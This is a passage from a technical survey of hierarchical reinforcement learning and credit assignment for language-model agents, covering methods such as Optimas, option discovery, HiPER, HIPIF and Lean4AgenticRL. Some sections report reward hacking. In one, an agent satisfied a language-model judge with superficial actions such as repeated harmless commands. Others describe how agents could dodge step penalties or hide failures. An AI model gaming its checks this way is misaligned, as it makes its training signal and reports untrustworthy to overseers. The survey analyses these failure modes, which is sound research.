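Suppose the robot later learns a shortcut, so that the route from door A takes only 2 steps. Going through door A now takes 5 steps in total and door B still takes 9, so a local reward that favours B is now wrong, although nothing about leaving the room has changed.

Similarly, an update to one component can change which outputs the earlier components should produce. The later components also receive new kinds of input, on which their local reward models may be unreliable. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new pairs after each accepted change and keeps training the local reward models on both these and stored older pairs. Dean and Lin's method also recomputes its exit values after every round, but Optimas makes smaller corrections instead of solving everything again.

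### How well it works

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. The table compares Optimas with the unmodified system and the best rival method on each task. DSPy and TextGrad improve prompts, LLMSelector chooses a language model for each component, and REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method.

| Task | Unmodified | Best rival method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation, accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
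| Medical questions, accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search, ranking score | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several documents, F1 | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Code generation, pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline. But for two of the five percentages in that average, they leave out a stronger result from their own table, REINFORCE on recommendations and the unmodified system on code. Against the best other score on every task, the average is 10.6%. Some test sets are also small, and the lead over REINFORCE is two or three more correct recommendations out of 99. The gains on biomedical search and on questions needing several documents are much larger.

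The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, from 65% on medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, which scored the outputs after seeing 20 examples, ranked them correctly 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A general-purpose judge evidently could not predict from a component's output how the rest of the system would use it. In further tests on two components, local rewards that ranked outputs more accurately usually led to higher global rewards.

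The alignment property requires the right order for every pair, so an accuracy of 78% falls well short of it. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to their training loss has the property. They also prove that, under further assumptions, Optimas reaches a point where changing any single component cannot help, though changing two together still might. For example, if the migration script and the rewritten queries share a poor naming scheme, replacing it in only one of them breaks the shop, so a method that changes one component at a time may keep the poor scheme.

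*MASPO* (2026), which tunes the prompts of cooperating agents, scores a new prompt by comparing it with the old one on the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that receive that output, and the final result. It also collects cases where an agent met its own objective but failed to support the system.

Such comparisons take a lot of computation on long tasks, because the system has to finish the job before it can compare final results. Wu and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using systems of three to five components. On product recommendation, Optimas used the equivalent of about 313 full runs, including 220 for training and updating the local rewards. In the ten-stage database job, with a 50% chance of success per stage, working shops are so rare that two candidate outputs from stage one would almost always tie at zero, and the local reward model would have nothing to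 learn from. At stage nine, half the runs succeed, so a trainer could begin with the last stages and work backward as they became reliable.

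## Can useful subgoals and skills be discovered automatically?

Working backward from the last stage requires a list of stages. Someone who has moved other shops to new databases could write one, but an unfamiliar job may have no such expert, and a poor division can make learning slower than no division at all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for the agent to find its own subtasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) reviews these methods and describes discovery as two steps. An algorithm first specifies what each option is for, usually by giving it its own reward, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. The second step is mostly ordinary reinforcement learning, so the methods differ mainly in the first. Researchers do not agree on what makes a subtask useful, so most methods maximise something easier to measure.

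Researchers developed many of these methods on mazes, Atari games and simulated robots, before language-model agents existed. The deep-learning results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods' failures still matter because some have reappeared in the training of language models.

### Bottlenecks and the graph Laplacian

A bottleneck is a small set of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway between two rooms. In the database job, a working connection to the new database might be one. McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that appear in successful attempts but not in failed ones. Their method needs several successes before it can start finding bottlenecks, so it is poorly suited to a job that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

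Other methods analyse a map of which states lead to which. One measure, betweenness, counts how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose a single doorway joins two rooms of 25 squares each. Every path between the rooms goes through the doorway, so the doorway lies on the shortest path for 625 of the 1,225 pairs of other squares. A square in a far corner lies on almost none of these paths. The algorithm uses the high-scoring states as subgoals and trains one option to reach each of them. According to Klissarov and colleagues, this method too requires the agent to solve the problem several times before discovery can begin.

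The graph Laplacian extracts similar information from the whole map at once. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states, and D a diagonal matrix with each state's number of neighbours. The normalised Laplacian is

L = D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

Each eigenvector e of this matrix assigns a number to every state. For a corridor of four squares, the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is (1, 0.71, −0.71, −1), so its values fall from one end to the other. An option based on it, called an eigenoption, receives a reward of e(s′) − e(s) for moving from state s to s′. This has the form of a potential-based reward, but it is the only reward the option maximises, so the option walks to the end with the highest value. Reversing the eigenvector's signs gives an option that walks the other way.

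Such options help an agent explore. In a corridor of 100 squares, an agent that steps left or right at random needs 9,801 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while an option that walks straight there needs 99. Jinnai and colleagues (2019) chose options that connect states at opposite extremes of the second eigenvector, in order to reduce a bound on the time a random walk takes to visit every state.

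Both approaches need a map of the states, though neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors without one. Klissarov and colleagues report good exploration with such approximations in Atari games and three-dimensional navigation. However, most of these approximations assume that the agent can sample states evenly from the whole environment, so researchers have had to widen the explored region gradually. A language-model agent rarely revisits a state, so its map would consist mostly of lines that never meet, with no doorways to find. The map also usually leaves out the reward, so a doorway to an empty room can score as highly as the doorway to the goal.

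### Chaining skills backward from the goal

Konidaris and Barto proposed skill chaining in 2009. The agent first learns an option that ends at the goal, along with the set of states from which this option usually succeeds. That set becomes the subgoal of a second option, whose own set of starting states becomes the subgoal of a third, and so on until one of these sets includes the state where the task begins. Each option therefore ends where the next one to run can start, which none of the methods above guarantees.

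The agent can learn where an option can start by training a classifier, using states from its successful runs as positive examples and states from its failed runs as negative ones. A later version updates its estimate after every step instead of waiting for the option to end. If the step reached the subgoal, the estimate for the previous state moves towards 1. Otherwise, it moves towards the estimate for the new state.

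A long chain needs a strict standard for "usually succeeds," because small risks of failure accumulate across its options, as they do across the stages of the database job.

Skill chaining cannot start until the agent has reached the goal, so it needs demonstrations or a separate way to explore. It can also get stuck while the options are still improving. If an option fails from some state, its estimated chance of success there falls and the agent tries it there less often. The option then gets less practice where it needs practice most, and its set of starting states can keep shrinking. Klissarov and colleagues describe adding an exploration bonus, as a remedy, for states where more practice would probably improve the option.

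*Depth Before Breadth* applies a similar idea to a single policy, extending the agent's set of solvable states backward along successful trajectories. It also needs at least one success to work back from.

### Learning options from the task's own reward

Option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, does without subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options. Training then adjusts each option's policy and termination condition by gradient, using the reward of the whole task. To decide whether option o should end in state s, it uses the advantage

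A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s)

Q(s,o) is the value of continuing with the option, and V(s) is the average value of the options the upper level would choose in that state. Training makes termination more likely where the advantage, Q(s,o) − V(s), is negative and less likely where it is positive.

In practice, options often collapse, either because every option shrinks to a single step or because one option runs for the whole episode and the upper level has nothing to decide. Bacon and colleagues attributed this to the task's reward, which doesn't favor longer options because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. The formula also shows how options can shrink to a single step. If the upper level always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so no option can have a positive advantage, and updates shorten options but never lengthen them.

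The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a constant c that training adds to the advantage. If continuing is worth 6.2 and choosing again is worth 6.3, the advantage is −0.1 and the option becomes more likely to end. Adding a c of 0.5 raises this to 0.4, and the option becomes more likely to continue. But the designer has to choose c for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues consider a more general solution an open problem. Hamidi and colleagues trained a small language model that had the same problem. On more than half of its turns, it replaced a subgoal that was only one turn old. Their penalty for early switching works much like a deliberation cost.

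HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, keeps explicit subgoals but uses the task's reward to train a manager to set them. Each goal is a desired change in the state, and the worker's reward is minus the distance between the state it reaches and the target state. If a robot at position (2,3) receives the goal (5,0), its target is (7,3), and stopping at (6,3) gives a reward of −1.

Training the manager and worker at the same time makes the manager's past experience misleading. Suppose the manager once set a goal of moving (5,0), but the untrained worker moved only (2,0). A better worker would now reach that goal, so the recorded result is out of date. HIRO replaces the stored goal with the one most likely to make the current worker take the recorded actions, perhaps (2,0), so the manager can keep learning from old data.

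HIRO still depends on an informative reward for the whole task. If successes are rare, the manager has little basis for choosing goals, and the worker may get good at reaching states that do not help with the task. HIRO also defines goals as differences between states, which are meaningful for a robot's coordinates but not for transcripts from a database job.

### Skills that only have to be different

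An agent can also practise before it has any task. *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN, by Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), trains a set of skills to be distinguishable from one another. At the start of each episode the algorithm picks a skill z at random, and the agent acts with z as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, guesses from each visited state which skill is running. The skill's reward in state s is

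r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the state gives no information about the skill, about 2.20 if the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 90%, and at most 2.30. DIAYN also rewards varied actions within each skill, which encourages exploration.

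This reward doesn't depend on any task, so skills can be perfectly distinct and still useless. In the database job, ten skills that each created a folder with a different name would earn close to the maximum reward. Klissarov and colleagues note that in practice the skills tend to cover only a small area, and their effects can be too unpredictable to combine into a plan. The skills are also tied to the states the agent visited while learning, so they may not work elsewhere.

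Later methods each changed the reward to address one of these problems. DADS rewards skills whose effects the agent can predict, LSD rewards large changes of state, and Relative VIC rewards a characteristic change instead of arrival at a particular place. Predictable effects make planning easier, but a skill that always creates the same folder, for example, is useless if the task doesn't need that folder.

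### Language models as a source of subgoals

A language model trained on human text has learned many common ways of dividing up work, so it can list plausible stages for the database job before any rollout has succeeded. The need for successful rollouts is the main obstacle for several of the methods above. The agent still has to carry out the listed stages, and researchers have tried different ways of getting it to do so.

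MaestroMotif (2025) starts with a written description of what each skill should do in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. A language model compares pairs of recorded game states and picks the one that better fits the description. A reward model learns from these choices with the same kind of pairwise loss that Optimas uses, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill. The language model also writes the code that decides when each skill may start and end, and the code that chooses among the skills. Klissarov and colleagues report that the system could recombine its skills for new tasks without more training, and that it did much better than agents trained specifically for each task.

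Voyager, a 2023 system for the game Minecraft, has the language model write skills as programs. It stores them in a library, proposes new goals, and builds later skills from earlier ones. As with LAGO's library of subagents, the model's weights stay the same, so without the library the model is no better than before.

If training also updates the policy that uses the library, outdated experience becomes a problem again, as in HIRO. One remedy is to train the skills first, freeze them, and then train the upper level. This makes learning more stable, but mistakes in the skills then go uncorrected.

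Klissarov and colleagues cite work by Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) for the idea that a single network can contain options or goals implicitly in its parameters, so a skill need not be a separate entry in a library. To reuse such an option deliberately, a trainer would first have to find out how to activate it. It would also be difficult to freeze one option while training another, since the two may share weights.

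Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, use language models both to choose subgoals and to write rewards for them. Their system, SKILL-LR, works in five steps:

1. A language model proposes several lists of subgoals. The system trains an agent with each list and keeps the one that gives the highest average return.
2. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, looks at the current image and names the active subgoal.
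3. The language model writes several reward functions that depend on the active subgoal. After a check that they run correctly in the environment, it selects one.
4. Another network reads the resulting signals over an episode and predicts the total return. The reward for each step is the change in this prediction. If picking up a key raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, that step earns 0.4.
5. PPO trains the agent on these rewards.

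SKILL-LR was tested on two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A list of these three subgoals worked better than a five-part list that added "navigate to key" and "navigate to door". Across four training runs per method, SKILL-LR learned fastest and varied least between runs. A version that judged every step against the whole task instead of the active subgoal learned more slowly, which suggests that the subgoals helped. Plain PPO, trained only on the sparse outcome reward, eventually caught up and in some cases finished about 5% higher.

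The second world has two locked doors and two keys. SKILL-LR did best there too, but only SKILL-LR and plain PPO completed all three training runs. The three other methods' return-predicting networks produced invalid numbers in most or all runs. These failures may be due more to numerical problems in the implementations than to the value of subgoals, so the comparison with PPO is more informative.

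SKILL-LR also needs more human input than its description suggests. To train the vision-language model to recognise subgoals, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wrote rules that read the game's internal state, such as labelling every moment before the agent holds the key as "pick up key". After three rounds of updates, the model matched 100% of these labels in training. The rules were sometimes wrong. When the agent dropped the key after opening the door, they labelled the subgoal as "pick up key" again, while the model correctly output "go to goal". Such rules are easy to write for a grid with one key and one door, but for the database job they would have to detect when a schema is good enough to build on, which is much of the original problem.

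### Testing a discovered skill

Finding subtasks can take more experience than solving the original task directly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore ask whether the discovered skills save more experience on later tasks than discovery used. Suppose discovery takes 50,000 rollouts, and the skills cut the rollouts needed to learn each new task from 10,000 to 6,000. Each new task then saves 4,000 rollouts, so it takes 13 new tasks to save more than discovery used. A learning curve from the task used to find the skills cannot show whether discovery saves rollouts overall, especially if it leaves out the rollouts spent on discovery.

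The more direct test is whether a skill speeds up learning on tasks that weren't used to find it. Solway and colleagues made this the objective in 2014. They define the best hierarchy as the one that lets an agent learn most efficiently across a distribution of tasks, and show how to find one that minimises the geometric mean of the samples needed per task. Under a geometric mean, halving the samples for an easy task counts as much as halving them for a hard one. But the method requires knowing which tasks to expect, and a hierarchy that suits one set of tasks can slow learning on another.

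Some discovery methods have passed tests of this kind. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal and the starting point in the four-room grid, the options option-critic had learned helped the agent adapt. Laplacian options also remained useful when researchers changed both the goal and the layout of the environment. These experiments typically alter one part of a task the agent has already learned, which is an easier test than a new kind of task. MaestroMotif's recombined skills had a harder test, though still within NetHack. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report no results on new tasks, so SKILL-LR's subgoals are only known to speed up learning on the tasks they were chosen for.

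Transfer is often a secondary aim of discovery methods. Klissarov and colleagues sort these methods into 15 families and mark which benefits each was explicitly designed to provide. Three were designed for transfer: meta-learning, which trains across many tasks from the start, and two that use language models to write rewards or to act directly. Most of the other families have some evidence of transfer, even though they weren't explicitly designed for it. Six families were designed for exploration, and a method with that aim can succeed by getting the agent to new states, even if no later task uses the skills it learned.

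## How can one agent's final reward be divided among its turns and subgoals?

Even an agent with a good list of subgoals may earn only one reward, at the end of the task. The trainer must then decide how much credit each turn and each subgoal deserves. Some methods divide this final reward using estimates of how promising each state was. Others add new rewards or penalties for single turns or stages, but the agent may learn to earn an added reward without getting better at the task.

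### The same credit for every turn

Suppose an agent trained with GRPO attempts one task four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training also makes the wasted turns in the two successes more likely and the good turns in the two failures less likely.

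Over enough rollouts these errors roughly cancel, because useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures. The main flaw of uniform credit is therefore noise. Suppose the agent takes an action in half of its rollouts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the others. In large groups, the action then gets a credit of +1 in 60% of the rollouts that include it and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.2. But the standard deviation is 0.98, so it takes about 96 rollouts with the action before this average is two standard errors from zero. A useless action gets zero credit on average, but training on any one batch can make it more or less likely by chance, and a long rollout contains many useless actions.

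### Comparing a turn with what was expected

One remedy is to train a critic, a network that predicts the total reward still to come from a given state. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over a turn, that turn can receive an advantage of +0.2 even if the agent fails later. ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024) applies this idea at two levels. As Hamidi and colleagues describe it, the upper level learns the value of whole turns by moving its prediction for each turn towards the reward received plus its prediction for the next turn, so a success at the end of a dialogue gradually raises the predictions for earlier turns. The lower level uses these values to train how the model chooses tokens within a turn. The critic can also learn from rollouts by older versions of the model, so ArCHer needs fewer new ones.

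A critic can overrate some states, and training then favours turns that lead to them. But the critic keeps learning from real outcomes, so as the agent reaches those states more often, it also produces the data that corrects the error.

GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) needs no critic. It finds states that several rollouts of the same task share and compares the rewards that followed. Suppose the agent must cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, and three of four rollouts reach a state where the agent is standing at the counter with the cup. In rollouts 1 and 4 it goes to the fridge and later succeeds. In rollout 2 it goes straight to the cabinet and fails. Without discounting, the three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so going to the fridge gets an advantage of +0.71 and going to the cabinet gets −1.41. GiGPO combines this with the advantage of the whole rollout. At a state that only rollouts 1 and 4 reach,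 the comparison gives zero because both succeeded, so the actions there get no extra credit.

GiGPO only compares outcomes, so it gives the agent nothing new to game. But it needs rollouts that share states. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lean4AgenticRL* that methods of this kind rely on very similar rollouts, which open-ended software tasks do not provide. In the database job, almost every state would be unique, so GiGPO would provide only GRPO's uniform advantage. The trainer could instead start several new rollouts from every decision, but Peng and colleagues rule this out because it takes too much computation for long interactive tasks.

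### Three decisions in one turn

Peng and colleagues' system, HiPER, uses a critic to give separate credit to the switch decision, the subgoal and the action that the model writes at each turn. For the switch decision, the model either writes KEEP and copies the old subgoal word for word, or writes SWITCH and then a new subgoal.

Consecutive turns with the same subgoal form a segment. Let q be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, o the subgoal, o′ the previous subgoal, a the action and s the state. Peng and colleagues show that the policy gradient splits into three parts:

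∇J = E[Σ (∇log π(q|s,o′)·A_switch + q·∇log π(o|s)·A_subgoal + ∇log π(a|s,o)·A_action)]

The sum runs over the turns of a rollout. The q in the middle part removes that part on KEEP turns, so the model gets no credit or blame for copying a subgoal.

Hierarchical advantage estimation computes the three advantages. Its critic outputs a high-level value, which predicts the reward still to come if the agent chooses a new subgoal now, and a low-level value, which predicts it if the agent continues with the current one. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead each advantage extends. At λ = 1 and without discounting, an action's advantage is the reward collected in the rest of the segment, plus the high-level value where the segment ends, minus the low-level value before the action.

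Suppose an agent has six turns to find and clean a cup. It finds the cup in three turns but fails to clean it, so its reward is 0. The high-level value is 0.5 at the start and 0.7 when the agent has the cup.

| Turn | Subgoal | Low-level value before the action | Action advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a cup | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Find a cup | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | Find a cup | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 4 | Clean the cup | 0.7 | −0.7 |
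| 5 | Clean the cup | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 6 | Clean the cup | 0.3 | −0.3 |

With GRPO, all six turns would have the same negative advantage. Here, the turns that found the cup get credit even though the rollout failed. But turns within a segment still partly share credit. The first turn lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 and still gets +0.2, because the segment ended well. With a smaller λ, that turn's credit would reflect its own effect more precisely but would depend more on the critic.

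For subgoals, the procedure treats each segment as one long step. At λ = 1, a subgoal's advantage is all the reward the agent receives from then on, minus the high-level value at the point where it chose the subgoal. "Find a cup" gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, even though the agent achieved it and only failed later. With the λ of 0.95 that Peng and colleagues used, the advantage is about −0.47. The upper level therefore keeps much of the noise of uniform credit, but spreads it over a few subgoals instead of dozens of turns.

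The switch advantage compares the critic's two outputs. For example, when the agent is already holding the cup, the critic might estimate a value of 0.7 for choosing a new subgoal and 0.3 for continuing to look for a cup, a difference of 0.4. If the model switches with a probability of 25%, the advantage is (1 − 0.25) × 0.4 = +0.3 for switching and (0 − 0.25) × 0.4 = −0.1 for keeping the current subgoal. This calculation doesn't use any observed reward directly, so any error in the difference between the two values becomes an error in the training signal.

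### What the proofs cover

Peng and colleagues prove that this gradient estimate is unbiased (correct on average) if λ is 1 and the critic is exact. Their experiments used a λ of 0.95 and a trained network as the critic, so the estimate may be biased.

They also prove that the action advantage varies no more than the one a standard single-level critic would give on the same rollouts. This is because the estimate replaces everything after the segment with its expected value, so luck in later segments doesn't affect it, and because the baseline takes the current subgoal into account, which explains some of the variation in reward. The proof again requires exact values and a λ of 1. It does not cover the subgoal or switch advantages, or include a comparison with GRPO or GiGPO.

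### How much of HiPER's lead comes from credit assignment

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Peng and colleagues report these success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, two-object tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82.8 | 75.0 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 97.4 | 95.5 | 83.3 |

HiPER's lead is largest on tasks where the agent has to find two objects and put both away, which take the most stages. It also passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. The extra critic output adds only 0.8% to PPO's memory use, though GRPO and GiGPO need no critic. With a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, the 7-billion-parameter agent did almost as well, reaching 96.1%.

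HiPER differs from the other methods in more than its advantages. Its prompt asks for subgoals, while the others used a standard prompt that asks the model to reason and then act. HiPER also subtracts a small amount from the reward on every KEEP turn, so that the agent does not hold one subgoal for the whole episode. Peng and colleagues tested both differences on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

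| Method | Standard prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER without the KEEP penalty | – | 76.6 |
| HiPER with the best KEEP penalty | – | 95.3 |

The subgoal prompt alone raised PPO's score by 13 points, about half of HiPER's lead over PPO with the standard prompt. Without the KEEP penalty, HiPER scored lower than PPO did with the subgoal prompt. The hierarchical advantages therefore helped only when combined with the penalty. Peng and colleagues did not try a similar penalty with PPO or GiGPO.

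The agent could also avoid some of the penalty by switching subgoals for no reason. Success earns 10 points, and at the best setting each KEEP turn subtracts 0.3, so an agent that keeps its subgoals on 20 turns loses 6 points. Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty can change which policy is best.

Tasks in both benchmarks are also short and scripted. ALFWorld has six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and tasks of the same type follow much the same sequence of stages. Episodes last at most 50 turns, and the prompt lists every action the agent can take, so the agent only has to copy one. WebShop episodes last at most 15 turns. A single stage of the database job might take 40 turns, and the agent would have no list of possible commands.

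HiPER lost its lead over GiGPO in another comparison. *HIPIF*, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model and gave the agent general action templates instead of a list of possible actions, reports 88.3% for HiPER on ALFWorld and 93.8% for GiGPO. On two other simulated environments, HiPER was about 15 points behind. Which method scores higher may therefore depend on the model and the prompt. *HIPIF*'s baseline figures may not all be reliable, because its results table gives PPO and another method, RLOO, identical scores on all six types of ALFWorld task. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly, so this is probably a copying error.

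### When the agent changes subgoals too often

HiPER's KEEP penalty encourages switching subgoals, but the small model that Hamidi and colleagues trained switched too often even with the penalty set to zero. When a model switches that often, most segments are a single turn long, so they have little effect on credit assignment.

Their method, STAC, corrects only the switch decision. After HiPER has computed and standardised the switch advantage, STAC subtracts 0.1 if the agent replaces a subgoal that is one turn old or keeps one that is at least eight turns old. The limit of eight is a rough estimate, since successful ALFWorld rollouts averaged 5.6 subgoals and 50 turns divided by 5.6 is about 9. STAC does not change the rewards, so the penalties do not directly affect the critic or the other two advantages.

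Using both penalties together raised the ALFWorld score from 83.3% to 91.4%. Most of that gain came from the penalty for switching subgoals too early, which reached 89.2% on its own, while the penalty for keeping a subgoal too long reached only 84.1%. With three runs per version, either separate effect could be due to chance. The gain from both penalties together was larger with another small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which went from 28.6% to 52.1%.

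On two-object tasks, success with Qwen3-0.6B rose from 23% to 81%, though HiPER's runs varied widely there. One HiPER run ended with correctly formatted output on only 1.6% of turns and still solved about 81% of tasks overall. Its subgoal structure had broken down, but this was not visible in the success rate, so it is unclear how much the agent still needed that structure.

An agent can also avoid the early-switching penalty by keeping a useless subgoal for one more turn. When Hamidi and colleagues raised both penalties from 0.1 to 0.4, early switching fell from 7.3% of turns to 2.2%, but success also fell, from 91.4% to 87.5%. The drop in success may be noise, but it would be expected if the agent were keeping subgoals just to avoid the penalty. Hamidi and colleagues did not test whether a simple ban on switching after one turn would work as well.

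### Rules that penalise clear mistakes

A trainer can also reward or penalise individual turns directly. Some methods use a language model to judge each turn. Wang and colleagues argue that existing step rewards mostly concern single tool calls, such as running one command, and can miss whether the agent is making progress on the task. They cite work in which such rewards made training worse. The agent can also learn to exploit the judge, since a turn that only looks useful can earn as much reward as a useful one.

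*HIPIF* uses fixed rules instead, and only for penalties. The agent writes its own subgoals, and once it finishes one, the system replaces the detailed history with a short record. A turn loses 0.1 points in each of these cases:

- The agent writes a subgoal that names no object or place in its surroundings.
- A subgoal ends with an error message such as "Nothing happens", in a rollout that eventually succeeds.
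- The same action has produced the same observation for the third time under one subgoal.
- The output lacks the required format.

Each turn's score is the final reward, 10 or 0, plus that turn's penalties. The method then subtracts the mean score of all turns in the group and divides by the standard deviation.

This division makes the size of the penalty matter less than it seems. In a group where half the turns belong to successful rollouts, the mean and the standard deviation are both about 5. A clean turn in a successful rollout gets about +1 and a penalised one gets about +0.98, so the penalty hardly matters. In a group where every rollout fails, the penalties are the only source of variation. If one turn in ten is penalised, each penalised turn gets −3 and every other turn gets +0.33. The group therefore provides a signal, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward would get none from it.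 But training also makes every turn without a penalty more likely, including those that caused the failure.

On ALFWorld, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 96.1% of tasks with the rules and 90.3% without them, a difference of about eight tasks in the 134-task test set. On VirtualHome, another household simulator, the figures were 63.3% and 57.9%, and on ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, they were 64.8% and 57.0%. *HIPIF* reports that doubling the penalty sped up early learning but made later training less stable.

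*HIPIF* restricts its penalties to clear errors partly to limit gaming, but the rules are still easy to get around. A subgoal passes the first rule if it mentions any visible object, even an irrelevant one. The agent also chooses when a subgoal ends, so it could hide a failure by taking one harmless action before ending the subgoal. *HIPIF* does not report either behaviour. Such rules would be harder to write for the database job, where a command can damage the data without producing an error message.

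### Checking the stages of a software task

Wang and colleagues apply step rewards to longer and more open tasks, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software or works in a terminal. Their method, Lean4AgenticRL, rewards whole stages of the work as well as single tool calls:

1. The agent explores the task and writes a plan. It then carries the plan out.
2. A language model turns the plan into stages, each with conditions that must hold at its start and its end, and assigns every step of the rollout to a stage.
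3. A checker decides whether each stage met its end conditions. Code in Python or in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, tests whatever it can. A language model judges the rest.
4. Another set of programs flags suspicious tool calls, such as the same command several times in a row or commands that do nothing.

A successful rollout earns 1 and a failed one −1. The stage result, also 1 or −1, counts half as much in a successful rollout and a fifth as much in a failed one. Each step in a stage therefore earns one of four rewards:

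| | Stage meets its conditions | Stage does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rollout fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A flagged tool call gets a reward of at most −1, even in a successful rollout. Training then compares each step with steps from the same kind of stage in other rollouts, for example one attempt to locate a bug with another. The steps don't have to start from identical states, as they do in GiGPO.

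The stage and tool-call rewards apply only in groups where no rollout succeeds or at least 75% do. Other groups use only the outcome reward. At a success rate of one in 1,024, as in the database job, about 97% of groups of 32 rollouts would contain no success, so the extra rewards would supply almost all of the training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation again cancels their small weight. If half the steps in a failed group earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those for real success and failure. Training therefore rewards fooling the stage checks most on tasks the agent can't yet solve.

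Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the penalties for suspicious tool calls and trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps. The agent learned to satisfy the language-model judge with superficial actions, such as printing text or repeating harmless commands. If a condition asked for repeated attempts at a fix, for example, it could rerun one test several times. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% over the untrained model. The agent solved 49.4% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.0% before training, so training on the gamed rewards still helped. With the penalties included in training, it solved 56.0%.

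GRPO with only an outcome reward did worse than the full method. On the same bug-fixing tasks, it improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that crediting every action in a successful rollout equally rewarded the faulty ones, but they did not test this. On terminal tasks, GRPO improved slowly and unevenly over 80 training steps and stayed below the full method.

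Longer training with the full method raised the 9-billion-parameter model to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 16.1% to 29.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. A stronger 27-billion-parameter model rose from 83.0% to 84.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 69.6% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench. These gains come from both the new rewards and reinforcement learning in general, so the shorter comparison with GRPO is better evidence for the effect of the rewards.

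On one terminal task, stage results differed between versions of the model that earned the same outcome reward. The 27-billion-parameter model failed the task before training and at steps 40 and 80, but the share of stages that met their conditions rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. At step 120, it passed all 5 of its stages and solved the task. The plans also became shorter, and an agent that learned to write plans with fewer or easier stages would show a similar rise. Wang and colleagues reduce the incentive to do this by rewarding the planning phase only for the final outcome.

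A language model writes the formal conditions, assigns the steps to stages, and often judges the result, so "verified" in the method's description does not mean that a proof covers the agent's work. The programs that flag tool calls catch only listed patterns, so an agent that found another way to convince the judge would receive the full stage reward.

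## How is an orchestrator trained while its subagents stay fixed?

Freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator avoids having to divide the final reward among hundreds of turns. Moonshot AI took this approach with its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 (*Kimi K2.5* technical report, 2026). In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviews 84 works and calls Kimi's system the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but according to Zhang, neither company has publicly documented whether it uses reinforcement learning to train that coordination.

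### Training only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can search the web, browse pages and run code itself. It can also delegate, using two tools. One creates a subagent with a name and standing instructions, and the other gives a subagent a task. Many subagents can work at once, and each sends back a single message when it finishes.

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from an intermediate stage of its training. The orchestrator attempts each task several times, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for that task's attempts, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. This advantage applies only to the tokens the orchestrator writes. The orchestrator receives the subagents' messages as observations, like the output of a command, and the training update excludes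 the steps that produced them.

One reason for leaving those steps out is credit assignment. Suppose ten subagents each look up a fact and one gets it wrong, but the orchestrator detects the conflict and answers correctly. If training also updated the subagents on the final reward, the one that made the mistake would get as much credit as each of the other nine.

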